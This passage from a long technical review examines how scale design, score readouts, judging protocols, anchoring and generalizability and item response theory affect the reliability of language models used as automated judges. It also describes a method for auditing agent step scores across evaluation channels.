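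Rounding accounts for part of that movement. If scores were spread evenly over a continuous scale, rounding them to a three-point scale would move them by 0.125 on average, and Jo and colleagues observed 0.146. With 21 points, rounding would move them by only about 0.013, but the observed shift was 0.078. The remainder includes disagreement between repeated scorings, which their measure does not subtract even though the models ran at default or recommended sampling settings rather than at temperature zero.

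Toxicity was by far the most sensitive, with 29% to 40% of the comments changing category, compared with 8% to 10% of the reviews. Toxicity runs from absent to severe, with no opposite, so a negative score has no obvious meaning. On a scale from −5 to 5, the models appeared to use 0 for "not toxic", although the prompt defined both ends and the middle. The conversion puts 0 at the midpoint, so a harmless comment is counted as moderately toxic and a 3 becomes 80.

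*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found the same fault with different models and compared their scores with human ratings. The study combined ten models, three prompts and four scales into 120 judge designs, and converted all scores to a 1–7 scale. On average, a design's mean score differed from the human mean by only 0.11 points. But judges that used a −3 to 3 scale overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, and changing the scale alone moved the mean toxicity score by up to 0.93 points. With the −3 to 3 scale excluded, the average difference between scales was only 0.07 points.

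Changing the scale moved the mean toxicity score by 0.19 points on average, more than the 0.15 from changing the model. For sentiment, the model mattered slightly more, at 0.08 points against 0.06 for the scale. The toxicity results therefore don't support the paper's claim that the model is the dominant source of variance.

The studies seem to disagree about rubrics. Jo and colleagues added a rubric that divided each construct into dimensions, which changed the sensitivity to scale by at most 0.007. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, the problem with the −3 to 3 scale shrank with longer prompts, the longest of which explained each value and gave scored examples. The results probably differ because a judge can learn what a 3 means from an explanation of the values but not from a description of toxicity. The instruction that worked for Kim and colleagues also assigned meanings to particular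 numbers.

More detail in the prompt can make judges stricter, and a team that monitors only accuracy would miss the change. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also asked judges whether answers to difficult exam questions matched the correct answer. With the shortest prompt, 81.3% of the judges' errors involved accepting a wrong answer. With the longest prompt this share fell to 52.4%, although accuracy hardly changed from its average of 96.5%. That average overstates the judges' accuracy, because their own consensus decided what counted as correct for most items.

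Stronger judges usually give steadier scores on unfamiliar scales. When Kim and colleagues replaced a 0–5 scale with 0.74–1.48 on mathematics and science questions, 99.1% of the scores from Llama 3.1 8B moved by more than 10 points, against 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus. Size alone doesn't guarantee steady scores. Llama 3.1 70B still had 94.0% of its scores move that much, and Qwen3 was slightly steadier with 8 billion parameters than with 32 billion. Among the five recent models Jo and colleagues tested, the choice of model explained only 1.3% of the variation in how often texts changed category, while the construct being measured explained 58.9%. So a better judge does not make a scale with negative numbers suitable for toxicity.

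### Reading the score from token probabilities

The judge's written score also discards information. At temperature zero it is simply the most likely token, however probable the other scores were. An alternative readout is the mean of the possible scores, each weighted by its probability. If *p*<sub>k</sub> is the probability of the token for score *k*, the mean is

$$S=\frac{\sum_k k\,p_k}{\sum_k p_k}$$

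The denominator is needed because some probability may go to tokens that are not scores. Without it, a score shrinks by a tenth when a tenth of the probability goes to those tokens. The invented probabilities below show how the two readouts can differ on a 1–5 scale.

| Answer | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Written score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 4 | 4.4 |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 4 | 3.5 |
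| Z | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 3.7 |

X and Y tie on the written score, but X has a much higher mean. Z gets the highest written score but has a lower mean than X, because the judge assigns almost as much probability to a low score as to a 5.

Ties like the one between X and Y are common because judges give most answers high scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve judges on pairs of answers for which GPT-4 had already picked the better one. Each judge scored one answer at a time, with no reference answer. On a 1–5 scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs, tied the two in 42.5% and scored the preferred answer lower in 7.4%. On a 1–10 scale, ties fell to 27.1%, but reversals of GPT-4's preference rose to 11.7%.

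A finer scale does not always reduce ties. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the written score with the mean on two benchmarks of answer pairs. GPT-4o's written scores tied more often on a 1–99 scale (20%) than on a 1–9 scale (17%). GPT-4o may have used a few numbers repeatedly, as GPT-5-mini did with 7.0.

The mean was more accurate than the most likely token in 92 of 120 comparisons across four judges and several ways of asking. When GPT-4o scored single answers without written reasoning, using the mean raised its accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0%. Nearly all of this gain came from breaking ties. A tie earns half a point in this test, and on the 17% of pairs where the written scores tied, the mean picked the right answer 72% of the time. That adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 of the 4.0 points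 gained. By the same calculation, breaking ties accounts for 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained by Llama 3.1 8B. So the mean is useful mainly for ranking answers that get the same written score.

Written reasoning reduces the benefit of using the mean of the score distribution. Once a judge has argued for a verdict, it assigns nearly all the probability to the score that fits the argument. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution was 10.3% of the scale's length without reasoning and 3.9% with it. When Wang, Zhang and Choi used the mean, leaving out the reasoning gave better results in 30 of 40 comparisons that involved numerical scores. These were older judges, and models that always reason before they answer may gain less from the mean. Leaving out the reasoning can also change the verdicts, as Yorke's label-only prompt did on Arena-Hard.

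Girrbach and colleagues tried two other readouts. For the first, they asked the judge whether the answer was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. This score ranked answers about as well as the probability-weighted mean, but it correlated poorly with graded ratings because most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. A judge may give "yes" a probability near 1 for both an adequate answer and an excellent one.

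The other readout uses the judge's activations, the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the model, instead of its output. Girrbach and colleagues trained a probe, a small and usually linear model, to predict an answer's quality from the activations at the point where the judge would write its rating. Probes recovered useful rankings from judges whose token probabilities were misleading, such as Qwen3 14B. But a probe learns from examples of good and bad answers, so its score depends on what counted as good in those examples as well as on the judge. Users need to check whether the score still measures the construct in the prompt.

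None of these readouts involves a random draw, so they largely remove repeat disagreement, but not the effect of the prompt's wording.

### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

A judge can score answer A above answer B and still choose B when it sees them together. Suppose A is well organised but gives a wrong date, and B is plain and correct. When scoring them separately, the judge may overlook the date and give A a 9 and B an 8. When it sees both, the conflicting dates draw its attention to the error. Comparisons can also mislead, for instance when the judge favours whichever answer comes first, so a disagreement between the two methods doesn't show which one is right.

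*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such conflicts occur on about 10,800 pairs of answers. With scores from 1 to 5, the rate was 23.32% for Llama 3.1 70B and 27.95% for GPT-4o. These figures are upper limits on true reversals because the definition of a conflict includes ties. A pair counts as a conflict if both answers score 4 but the judge picks a winner, or if they score 4 and 3 but the judge calls them equal. *TrustJudge* also recorded a tie whenever the judge's choice changed with the order of the answers, so position bias contributes to the count.

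Some of the conflicts come from the coarse scale. When Wang, Song and colleagues used means over token probabilities on the same five-point scale, the conflict rate fell to 17.08% for Llama but only to 25.50% for GPT-4o. With their full method, which also uses a 100-point scale, the rates were 14.89% and 22.60%. Most of the conflicts remained even with much finer scores.

Pairwise choices can also contradict each other. A judge may prefer A to B and B to C, but not A to C, so no ranking fits all its verdicts. More often, according to Wang, Song and colleagues, it calls A and B equal and B and C equal, but then picks a winner between A and C. When GPT-4o was the judge, 24.33% of sets of five answers contained at least one contradiction. Adding up the probabilities of each verdict over both orders of the two answers, instead of declaring a tie when the orders disagreed, reduced this to 6.01%.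 Separate scores cannot produce such contradictions, because numbers always have an order.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated both protocols 50 times on 29 pairs of good answers, with two small OpenAI models as judges. On average, 13.6% of a judge's choices went against its own majority verdict. Two single runs disagree more often than that. If 14% of the choices on a question go against the majority, two runs will differ with probability 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or 24%. The mean scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither judge's scores reliably favoured one side.

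Yagubyan concludes that forced choices exaggerate quality differences that do not exist, but the scores may have missed real differences because both sets of answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, which left little room for a difference to show. One judge also never changed its verdict on 8 of the 29 questions, and the other never did on 10. The experiment had no independent labels to show whether these constant preferences reflect quality or bias, and it did not measure how often a judge chose the answer with the lower score.

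Testing which protocol is right requires pairs in which the better answer is known. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates pairs of conversations about a reference document, in which one assistant makes a single deliberate mistake, such as contradicting itself or refusing a question that the document answers. The judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, finds the turn with the mistake and names the type of mistake. This guards against lucky guesses, since a judge choosing at random would pick the better conversation half the time.

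Tang and colleagues generate the two conversations separately instead of inserting the mistake into a copy. With a copy, the judge could find the mistake by looking for where the texts differ. Any pairwise test built from minimal edits allows the same shortcut. A judge that passes such a test may still miss the same error when it scores the answer on its own.

Whether a judge is more accurate when it chooses between two answers or scores each alone depends partly on the judge. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that GPT-4o reached 90.5% on RewardBench by choosing and 88.0% by scoring separately. Llama 3.1 8B did better with separate scores, reaching 79.3%, while its best result with choices was 74.2%. They suggest that a judge needs more ability to make use of a second answer. Scoring both answers in one prompt, a compromise between the two methods, brought the small judges close to their results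 with separate scoring or above them on one of the two benchmarks.

The protocols also suit different purposes. A pairwise verdict can reveal a small difference between two answers that would both get a 9, and the judge's severity doesn't affect it. But it gives a winner even when both answers are wrong, so it can't show whether an answer meets a pass mark. Pointwise scores can, if their overall level is accurate, but the random error in a single score may be larger than the difference being measured. Yagubyan puts the margin of error at about ±1.2 points out of 10 for these judges. Ranking 100 answers takes 100 pointwise scores, but 4,950 comparisons if every pair is compared once.

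### When the judge sees an earlier score

Pointwise scoring assumes that the judge assesses each answer independently. Many automated systems violate this assumption by keeping a record of earlier attempts in the judge's prompt. For example, a writing tool may ask a model to revise a text until a judge gives it at least 4 out of 5, and show the judge the previous draft's score each time.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 20 fixed texts and eight judges. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the criteria. In another, the prompt also described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark of 4, so it contained no information about the text, but they did not disclose this in the prompt.

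The added lines lowered the average score for seven of the eight judges by more than the choice of texts could explain. The average fell by 0.706 points on the 0–5 scale with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 0.411 with GPT-4.1, but barely changed with Llama 3.1 8B. The share of texts that passed fell by 22.3 percentage points with Claude and 14.4 with GPT-4.1. The effect was weak for code reviews and much stronger for summaries, stories and factual answers.

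Kapetanovic and colleagues call this anchoring, after the human tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Their data suggest a somewhat different mechanism. If the number itself caused the effect, a previous score of 0.5 should lower the new score much more than a 3.5 would. In the token probabilities, most clearly for GPT-4.1, adding the lines changed the distribution markedly, but the size of the previous score made little further difference. The judge may simply have been reacting to evidence that an earlier version had failed. The design cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the attempt number, and because every earlier score was a failing one, it does not show whether a high score would raise the next.

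Earlier labels had a similar effect on a classification task from industry, where people had provided the correct labels. When the prompt included a wrong earlier label, the judge switched to it in 10.18% of the cases it had classified correctly without it. Neither telling the judge to ignore the earlier result nor asking it to reason step by step reduced the shift in numerical scores.

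## How can the sources of variation be separated, and how many prompts, judges and items are needed?

Most experiments described so far changed one thing at a time, so they can't show how a judge's sensitivity to wording compares with the differences between judges or the noise between repeats. Generalizability theory estimates all three from one set of scores. It also predicts how reliable an average would be with more prompts, judges or repeats. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out the theory in 1972 for behavioural measurements such as tests.

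### Splitting a score into parts

Kishore's tutorial works through a simulated example. Kishore chose the size of every effect and generated the scores from those sizes, so the results illustrate the method and are not evidence about real judges. In the example, 120 English learners each write to a professor to ask for more time. Three LLM judges score each request from 0 to 5 under four wordings of the same instruction, five times per combination, for a total of 7,200 scores.

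The researcher first names the object of measurement, meaning the things that the scores should tell apart. Here these are the learners' requests. Next come the facets, which are the conditions that could have been different without changing the question: prompts, judges and runs. The researcher must also say which other prompts and judges would have been acceptable, because the results generalize only to those. The score of request *p* under prompt *q* from judge *m* on run *r* is then a sum:

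$$X_{pqmr}=\mu+\underbrace{\nu_p}_{\text{request}}+\underbrace{\nu_m+\nu_q+\nu_{qm}}_{\text{severity}}+\underbrace{\nu_{pm}+\nu_{pq}+\nu_{pqm}}_{\text{interactions with the request}}+\underbrace{\nu_r}_{\text{repeats}}$$

The overall average is *μ*, and every *ν* is a deviation from it. For example, *ν*<sub>m</sub> is the severity of judge *m*, and *ν*<sub>pm</sub> is the interaction between request and judge, meaning the points that judge *m* gives to request *p* beyond what the judge's severity and the request's quality would predict. The last term combines unexplained error with any variation between repeats of the same call. A statistical model estimates how much each term varies.

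| Source | Variance | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Real differences between requests (p) | 1.089 | signal |
| Prompt severity (q) | 0.053 | absolute error only |
| Judge severity (m) | 0.077 | absolute error only |
| Prompt severity that differs by judge (qm) | 0.009 | absolute error only |
| Prompts reorder requests (pq) | 0.052 | relative and absolute error |
| Judges reorder requests (pm) | 0.154 | relative and absolute error |
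| Combinations of prompt and judge reorder requests (pqm) | 0.072 | relative and absolute error |
| Repeats and unexplained error (r) | 0.108 | relative and absolute error |

Relative error is the error that matters for ranking. It includes only the terms that affect some requests differently from others. If each request's score is an average over *n*<sub>q</sub> prompts, *n*<sub>m</sub> judges and *n*<sub>r</sub> runs, the relative error variance is

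$$\sigma^2_\delta=\frac{\sigma^2_{pq}}{n_q}+\frac{\sigma^2_{pm}}{n_m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{pqm}}{n_qn_m}+\frac{\sigma^2_r}{n_qn_mn_r}$$

Absolute error matters when the level of the score counts, as with a pass mark, so it also includes severity:

$$\sigma^2_\Delta=\sigma^2_\delta+\frac{\sigma^2_q}{n_q}+\frac{\sigma^2_m}{n_m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{qm}}{n_qn_m}$$

The generalizability coefficient, E*ρ*², and the dependability coefficient, *Φ*, compare the signal with each kind of error:

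$$E\rho^2=\frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p+\sigma^2_\delta}\qquad\qquad\Phi=\frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p+\sigma^2_\Delta}$$

With one prompt, one judge and one run, relative error is 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108 = 0.386, so E*ρ*² is 1.089/1.475, or 0.74. Severity adds 0.139 to the error, so *Φ* is lower, at 0.67.

Yet in the same data, repeats of a single configuration have a median Krippendorff's alpha (chance-corrected agreement) of 0.93. A repeat keeps the same prompt and judge, so a judge's tendency to score a particular request high recurs every time and looks like a real difference between requests. Counting such interactions as signal in the formula gives (1.089 + 0.278)/1.475, which is also 0.93.

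The same variances predict how other designs would perform:

| Prompts | Judges | Runs | Calls per request | E*ρ*² | *Φ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Five repeats raise the coefficient only to 0.78, because they reduce only the last term. Two prompts with two judges raise it to 0.88 with one fewer call. Kishore also built a length bonus into all three judges, worth 0.23 points per standard deviation of length. Because the judges share the bonus, it counts as a real difference between requests and raises both coefficients.

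### Fixed and random judges

The figure of 0.74 treats the judges as random, meaning the three are a sample from a larger set of acceptable judges. If a team intends to use only these three, it can treat them as fixed. Their average tendency to score a particular request high or low then becomes part of what the scores measure. With four prompts, three judges and one run, E*ρ*² rises from 0.93 to 0.98. The scores are the same, but the claim is narrower because it no longer extends to how other capable judges would score the requests.

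In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimated such variances from real judgments. He treats prompts as random and judges as fixed, because teams usually pick a judge on purpose. His intervals still include variance for new judges, so they are wider than a fixed panel requires. One of his data sets comes from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and contains 141 answers that three judges labelled safe or unsafe. He was estimating the average safety score, so judges' severity counted as error. Differences between judges made up 43.8% of the variance of that average, and the interaction between answers and judges made up another 16.7%.

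Prompt wording by itself contributed less than 0.5% of the variance, but the interaction between prompts and judges contributed 12.4%. Changing the wording moved individual judges' averages in different directions, and these shifts mostly cancelled out across the panel. Three judges are few for an estimate of this kind, although the judge-related terms still made up 68% to 83% of the variance when Messing left out any one judge.

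Collecting more items does not remove the error that comes from using only one judge and one prompt, and it can make the usual confidence interval more misleading. Messing tested this with matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. He computed 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt, then checked whether they contained the average over three judges and five prompts. With 2,000 matches, only 78% of the intervals did. Adding matches had narrowed the interval around the average for one judge and prompt, which can differ from the average over all of them.

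### A ceiling that more items cannot raise

For a leaderboard, the object of measurement is the system. Anand (2026) applied the theory to this case in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, using about 350,000 judgments. The 42 systems were 14 models, each with three prompt configurations. Nine judges each scored the systems' answers three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The items came from three public benchmarks of open-ended requests, MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. Anand also built a fourth set by selecting items on which systems' scores differ widely. The systems used for that set differed in a few ways.

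With *s* for system, *i* for item and *j* for judge, the relative error variance is

$$\sigma^2_\delta=\frac{\sigma^2_{si}}{n_i}+\frac{\sigma^2_{sj}}{n_j}+\frac{\sigma^2_{sij}}{n_in_j}+\frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_in_jn_r}$$

Every term except the second has the number of items in its denominator. If a single judge scores an ever larger number of items, the other terms go to zero and the coefficient approaches

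$$\frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s+\sigma^2_{sj}}$$

If a judge rates one system's style higher than other judges do, that difference recurs on every item, so averaging over items does not remove it. For MT-Bench, the variance between systems was 0.044, and the variance from the interaction between systems and judges was about 0.029. Adding items therefore cannot raise the coefficient above about 0.044/0.073, or 0.60. With 30 items, the coefficient was 0.46.

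Anand's nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an older model and a second copy of one judge from a different provider. No team would use that panel in practice, so Anand bases the interpretation on the six current models. The last two columns below give the number of judges needed for a coefficient of 0.8 with 30 items and three repeats.

| Items from | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed (nine) | Judges needed (six) |
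|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Screened set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

A ceiling follows from the algebra, but its height depends on which judges are included. With current judges, three of the four sets exceed the conventional standard of 0.8. Anand writes that a single current judge still cannot reach 0.8 on MT-Bench, but the estimate is 0.798 with an interval from 0.68 to 0.87, so the true value could be on either side of 0.8.

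The ceiling also depends on the systems. When Anand treated the 14 models as the objects, instead of their 42 configurations, the nine-judge ceiling for MT-Bench fell from 0.600 to 0.404. The smallest difference between two systems that can be distinguished from error, 1.96√(2*σ*²<sub>δ</sub>), avoids this problem because it does not include the variance between systems. For MT-Bench it was 0.63 points with 30 items and one judge, and 0.54 with the full 80 items. All 17 improvements on MT-Bench that Anand found in published papers were smaller than this, with a median of 0.17 points.

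This comparison is somewhat strict, because the threshold comes from the nine-judge panel and treats judges as random, while a paper may claim only that its system improved according to one named judge. The threshold is also lenient in one way, because a true difference of exactly that size would be statistically significant only about half the time.

These estimates require a new reply to each repeated request, which Anand did not have at first. The service that passed requests to the models stored their replies, and for 99.8% of repeated requests it returned an identical copy of the earlier reply. Variation between repeats would have been estimated as zero, making every judge look perfectly consistent. Anand detected the fault from the identifiers attached to the replies.

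### Changing the protocol

The judges in Anand's main experiment used one generic scoring instruction for all items. On 33 MT-Bench questions, with the same 38 systems and eight judges, switching to the benchmark's own protocol raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 and reduced the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 with 30 items from 18 to 3. The benchmark's protocol has a different prompt, a 1–10 scale and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding, so the experiment does not show which change helped.

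Estimates of how many items are needed become unstable when the target is near the ceiling. Before Anand matched the two data sets, the ceiling was 0.804 and a single judge needed 860 items to reach 0.8. After matching, the ceiling was 0.798, and no number of items was enough. A target further below the ceiling gives a more useful estimate. To reach 0.75, one judge needs 77 items and two judges need 30.

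Anand also tested pairwise scoring. Four judges compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 items and saw each pair in both orders. The ceiling rose to 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1, and stayed above 0.95 without the oldest models. Anand concludes that the low ceiling is specific to pointwise scoring and does not apply to LLM judges in general.

Pairwise scoring probably reduces disagreement between judges about which systems are better, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Anand compares the pairwise result with pointwise ceilings of 0.600 to 0.798, which leaves out the six current judges' ceilings of 0.918 and 0.929 on two of the item sets. The pairwise test also used fewer judges and a different selection of systems. Measuring the size of the reduction would require a matched comparison.

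Pairwise comparison also introduces an order effect that pointwise scoring doesn't have. On average, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its answer first than when the judge saw it second. This advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, so it does not cancel when every system appears in the same position. Judging each pair in both orders balances it out. In 53 published comparisons of win rates, the median improvement was 7.0 points, which is smaller than the average advantage of going first. Only about 16% of the papers in Anand's audit controlled the order.

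### Spending a fixed number of calls

In Anand's MT-Bench data, the best use of 120 calls per system was 30 items, four judges and one run. With 1,080 calls, it was 108 items, ten judges and one run. Messing's results for AILuminate also suggest that repeating runs adds little. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% and took nine times as many calls. Going on to five prompts and eight repeats cut it by only another 5% and took 120 times as many calls as the original design.

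These designs assume that every judge scores every item, which is not necessary. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, let a fixed panel of judges take turns, so that each answer needs only one call. They describe each judge by an offset, its average deviation from the panel's mean score for a given system. If a team draws *K* judges from a panel of *K*<sub>tot</sub> and has all of them score everything, the offsets add this much variance to the system's score:

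$$\frac{\sigma^2_\gamma}{K}\cdot\frac{K_{tot}-K}{K_{tot}-1}$$

Here *σ*²<sub>γ</sub> is the variance of the offsets. Like Anand's ceiling, the expression does not include the number of items, but it becomes zero when the whole panel takes part. Having the judges take turns achieves this without extra calls, because each judge scores the same number of answers and the offsets sum to zero.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on MT-Bench with five models that served as both contestants and judges. They drew 5,000 samples with five calls per question and checked how often a sample's top model differed from the full panel's top model.

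| Who scores | Different top model |
|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51.3% |
| A random judge for each answer | 32.8% |
| All five judges on one answer per question | 27.2% |
| Five judges taking turns | 20.0% |

With 50 calls per question, the figure fell to 0.2% when judges took turns but stayed near half with one judge. On MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health conversations on which the models' scores varied much less, all three multi-judge methods found the panel's favourite every time. Taking turns cancels only a judge's average offset, so if a judge is unusually harsh on certain questions, that remains as noise. The reference is the panel's own average, so it includes any errors shared by all five judges.

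The same idea applies when judges are treated as random. Anand's formula and nine-judge variances for MT-Bench give a relative error variance of about 0.020 when four judges each score the same 30 items. Using the same 120 calls to score 120 items once each, with the four judges taking turns, would reduce it to about 0.013, because *σ*²<sub>si</sub> would be divided by 120 instead of 30. However, every system would have to answer four times as many questions, and MT-Bench has only 80.

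Neither design guarantees that the judges are right. When Anand went from ten items and one judge to fifty items and nine judges on SummEval, the generalizability coefficient rose from 0.711 to 0.959, but agreement with the human experts' ranking (Kendall's tau) rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

### What item response theory adds

Generalizability theory treats scores as equally spaced, so that the step from 1 to 2 counts as much as the step from 4 to 5. It also summarises each facet in a single variance, which doesn't identify the prompt or judge at fault. Item response theory instead models the probability of each score. In the version used by Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, the probability that an answer of quality *θ* scores at least *k* under prompt *q* is

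$$P(\text{score}\ge k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_q(\theta-\beta_{qk})}}$$

The threshold *β*<sub>qk</sub> is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of scoring *k* or more, so a harsher prompt has higher thresholds. The discrimination *α*<sub>q</sub>, which can also differ between prompts, measures how sharply the prompt separates good answers from bad ones. For an answer one unit above the threshold, the probability of scoring *k* or more is 88% if *α* is 2 but only 62% if it is 0.5.

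Choi and colleagues gave seven judges an original prompt and three versions slightly altered with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. For each version, they calculated how much estimated quality varied among answers with the same score, then how much this figure changed between versions. They considered a change of up to 10% acceptable. For fluency on SummEval, the change was 6% for GPT-4o and 60% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. No judge was acceptable on every criterion.

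Many-facet Rasch models, a related family, give every judge a severity and every question a difficulty on one common scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted them to nine LLMs that rated social media comments on ten questions, ranging from disrespect to calls for genocide. The log-odds of choosing answer *k* over the one below it are

$$\theta-\delta-\alpha-\tau_k$$

where *θ* is how hateful the comment is, *δ* the difficulty of the question, *α* the severity of the judge and *τ*<sub>k</sub> the threshold for that answer. The model also allows a separate interaction for each judge and question. Of these 90 interactions, 30 differed significantly from zero, so correcting each judge's overall severity would not have aligned its answers with the human scale.

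The thresholds should rise from each answer to the next. For the questions on dehumanization, violence and genocide, they had no consistent order, so some of the middle answers were not the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness. Averaging such answers wrongly treats them as five even steps. Measuring agreement between judges does not detect this problem, and the judges agreed well on violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758.

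The model's residuals, the differences between actual and expected scores, show which items cause problems. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted one Rasch model to human ratings on SummEval and another to ratings by 17 small open LLMs. Reliability was 0.948 for the LLM panel and 0.859 for the human panel. Between the seven largest LLMs and the three human experts, estimates of summary quality correlated at 0.688, but the sizes of the residuals correlated at only 0.092. Noise in the average of three experts lowers the second correlation. However, the full panels also showed a large, systematic difference on consistency with the source article, where residuals were large in 74.7% of cases for the LLMs and 50.8% for people. The reliability coefficient alone would not reveal such cases, which a team could send to human reviewers.

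### Coefficients that describe the answers instead of the judge

Some older reliability statistics are appealing for LLM judges because they need only one round of scoring and no correct answers. Zhu tested three of them on the science answers described in the first section. The first, KR-20, measures how consistently the lines of a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the error-free gold verdicts.

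A value of 0.52 therefore provides almost no information about this judge. With one judge and one prompt, the data contain no variation between scorers, and the judge's errors cannot be separated from the differences between answers and checklist lines. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers differ more in quality.

The same dependence affects every reliability ratio, including E*ρ*². Choi and colleagues use one called marginal reliability, and write that a judge below their limit of 0.7 "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu objects that this value depends on the answers being scored, and Choi and colleagues' own results support the objection. When the question was whether a chatbot's reply was understandable, yes or no, all seven judges had marginal reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53. It is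 more likely that the replies hardly differed, or that a yes-or-no scale carried too little information, than that all seven judges were unable to recognise an understandable reply.

The other two statistics can be mistaken for the share of correct pass-or-fail decisions. One is *Φ*(*λ*), a version of the dependability coefficient for a particular pass mark. It is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, not a probability. With a pass mark of six, 90.0% of the judge's decisions were correct, but *Φ*(*λ*) was 0.516, and it was only 0.541 even for the error-free verdicts.

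Livingston–Lewis accuracy, the third statistic, was 0.759 for the judge and 0.750 for the error-free verdicts. It treats the ten claims in a checklist as a sample from a larger set and estimates whether an answer's result reflects its standing on the whole set. This estimate is useful for assessing the checklist, but it doesn't measure the judge's accuracy. Zhu recommends computing each statistic on gold verdicts as well, which makes it easy to see when the two have been confused.

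### Which prompts and judges belong in the universe?

Estimates for a facet are imprecise when a study has only a few examples of it. In Kishore's simulation, the variance of judge severity was 0.077, but with three judges its 95% interval ran from 0.020 to 4.136. In Zhu's simulated studies with 210 answers and three wordings, *Φ* averaged 0.865, and the middle 90% of values ran from 0.667 to 0.988. Kishore recommends six to ten checked wordings, which are easy to add. Suitable judges are scarcer, so a team may have to treat its panel as fixed and limit its claim to those judges.

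It is harder to decide which prompts count as acceptable, and the researchers disagree. Kishore's wordings may request different output formats. Messing keeps the answer format constant, along with the rubric, the inserted text, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method. Choi and colleagues go further and treat even a full-sentence paraphrase as a new instrument. Two coefficients of 0.9 can therefore look the same in a table even though one across prompts that differ only in typing errors is a much weaker result than one across different roles and formats.

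A single faulty prompt can greatly increase the share of variance attributed to prompts. Messing also analysed MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, using five prompts he wrote. One did not tell the models to answer with a letter, and as a result many replies were cut off at the length limit. He excluded that prompt because it broke his rule on answer format, and the other four accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. If he had included it and marked the cut-off replies wrong, prompts would have accounted for 70%.

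## How can an audit show that a conclusion depends on the channel?

Variance estimates measure how much the ranking of answers generally changes with the prompt and judge. They don't show whether a particular conclusion, such as "the revision improved the draft", would change if the scores came from another channel.

To show that a conclusion depends on the channel, an auditor has to compare the improvement measured through one channel with the improvement measured through the other. A difference in raw scores isn't enough, because a harsher judge that lowers both drafts' scores by the same amount still measures the same improvement.

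### Four scores for one comparison

Zhang and Li designed such an audit for AI agents, which work through a task in steps such as planning, searching and drafting. Developers often want a score for each step, for example to use as a training reward. One way to get it is to have a judge score the state of the task before and after the step and take the difference, which Zhang and Li call Agent Step Value.

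Let *F*<sub>ρ</sub>(*x*) be the score of state *x* through channel *ρ*, with *x*<sup>−</sup> the state before the step and *x*<sup>+</sup> the state after it. The gain in that channel is

$$G^{\rho}=F_{\rho}(x^+)-F_{\rho}(x^-)$$

The auditor freezes both states, scores each of them through two channels, *ρ*<sub>0</sub> and *ρ*<sub>1</sub>, and subtracts one gain from the other:

$$\Omega=\left[F_{\rho_1}(x^+)-F_{\rho_1}(x^-)\right]-\left[F_{\rho_0}(x^+)-F_{\rho_0}(x^-)\right]$$

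If channel *ρ*<sub>1</sub> merely adds a constant to every score, the constant cancels inside the first bracket and *Ω* is zero. Any other value is an interaction. (Real scores also contain noise, so an auditor has to repeat each channel to find out how much of *Ω* is random.)

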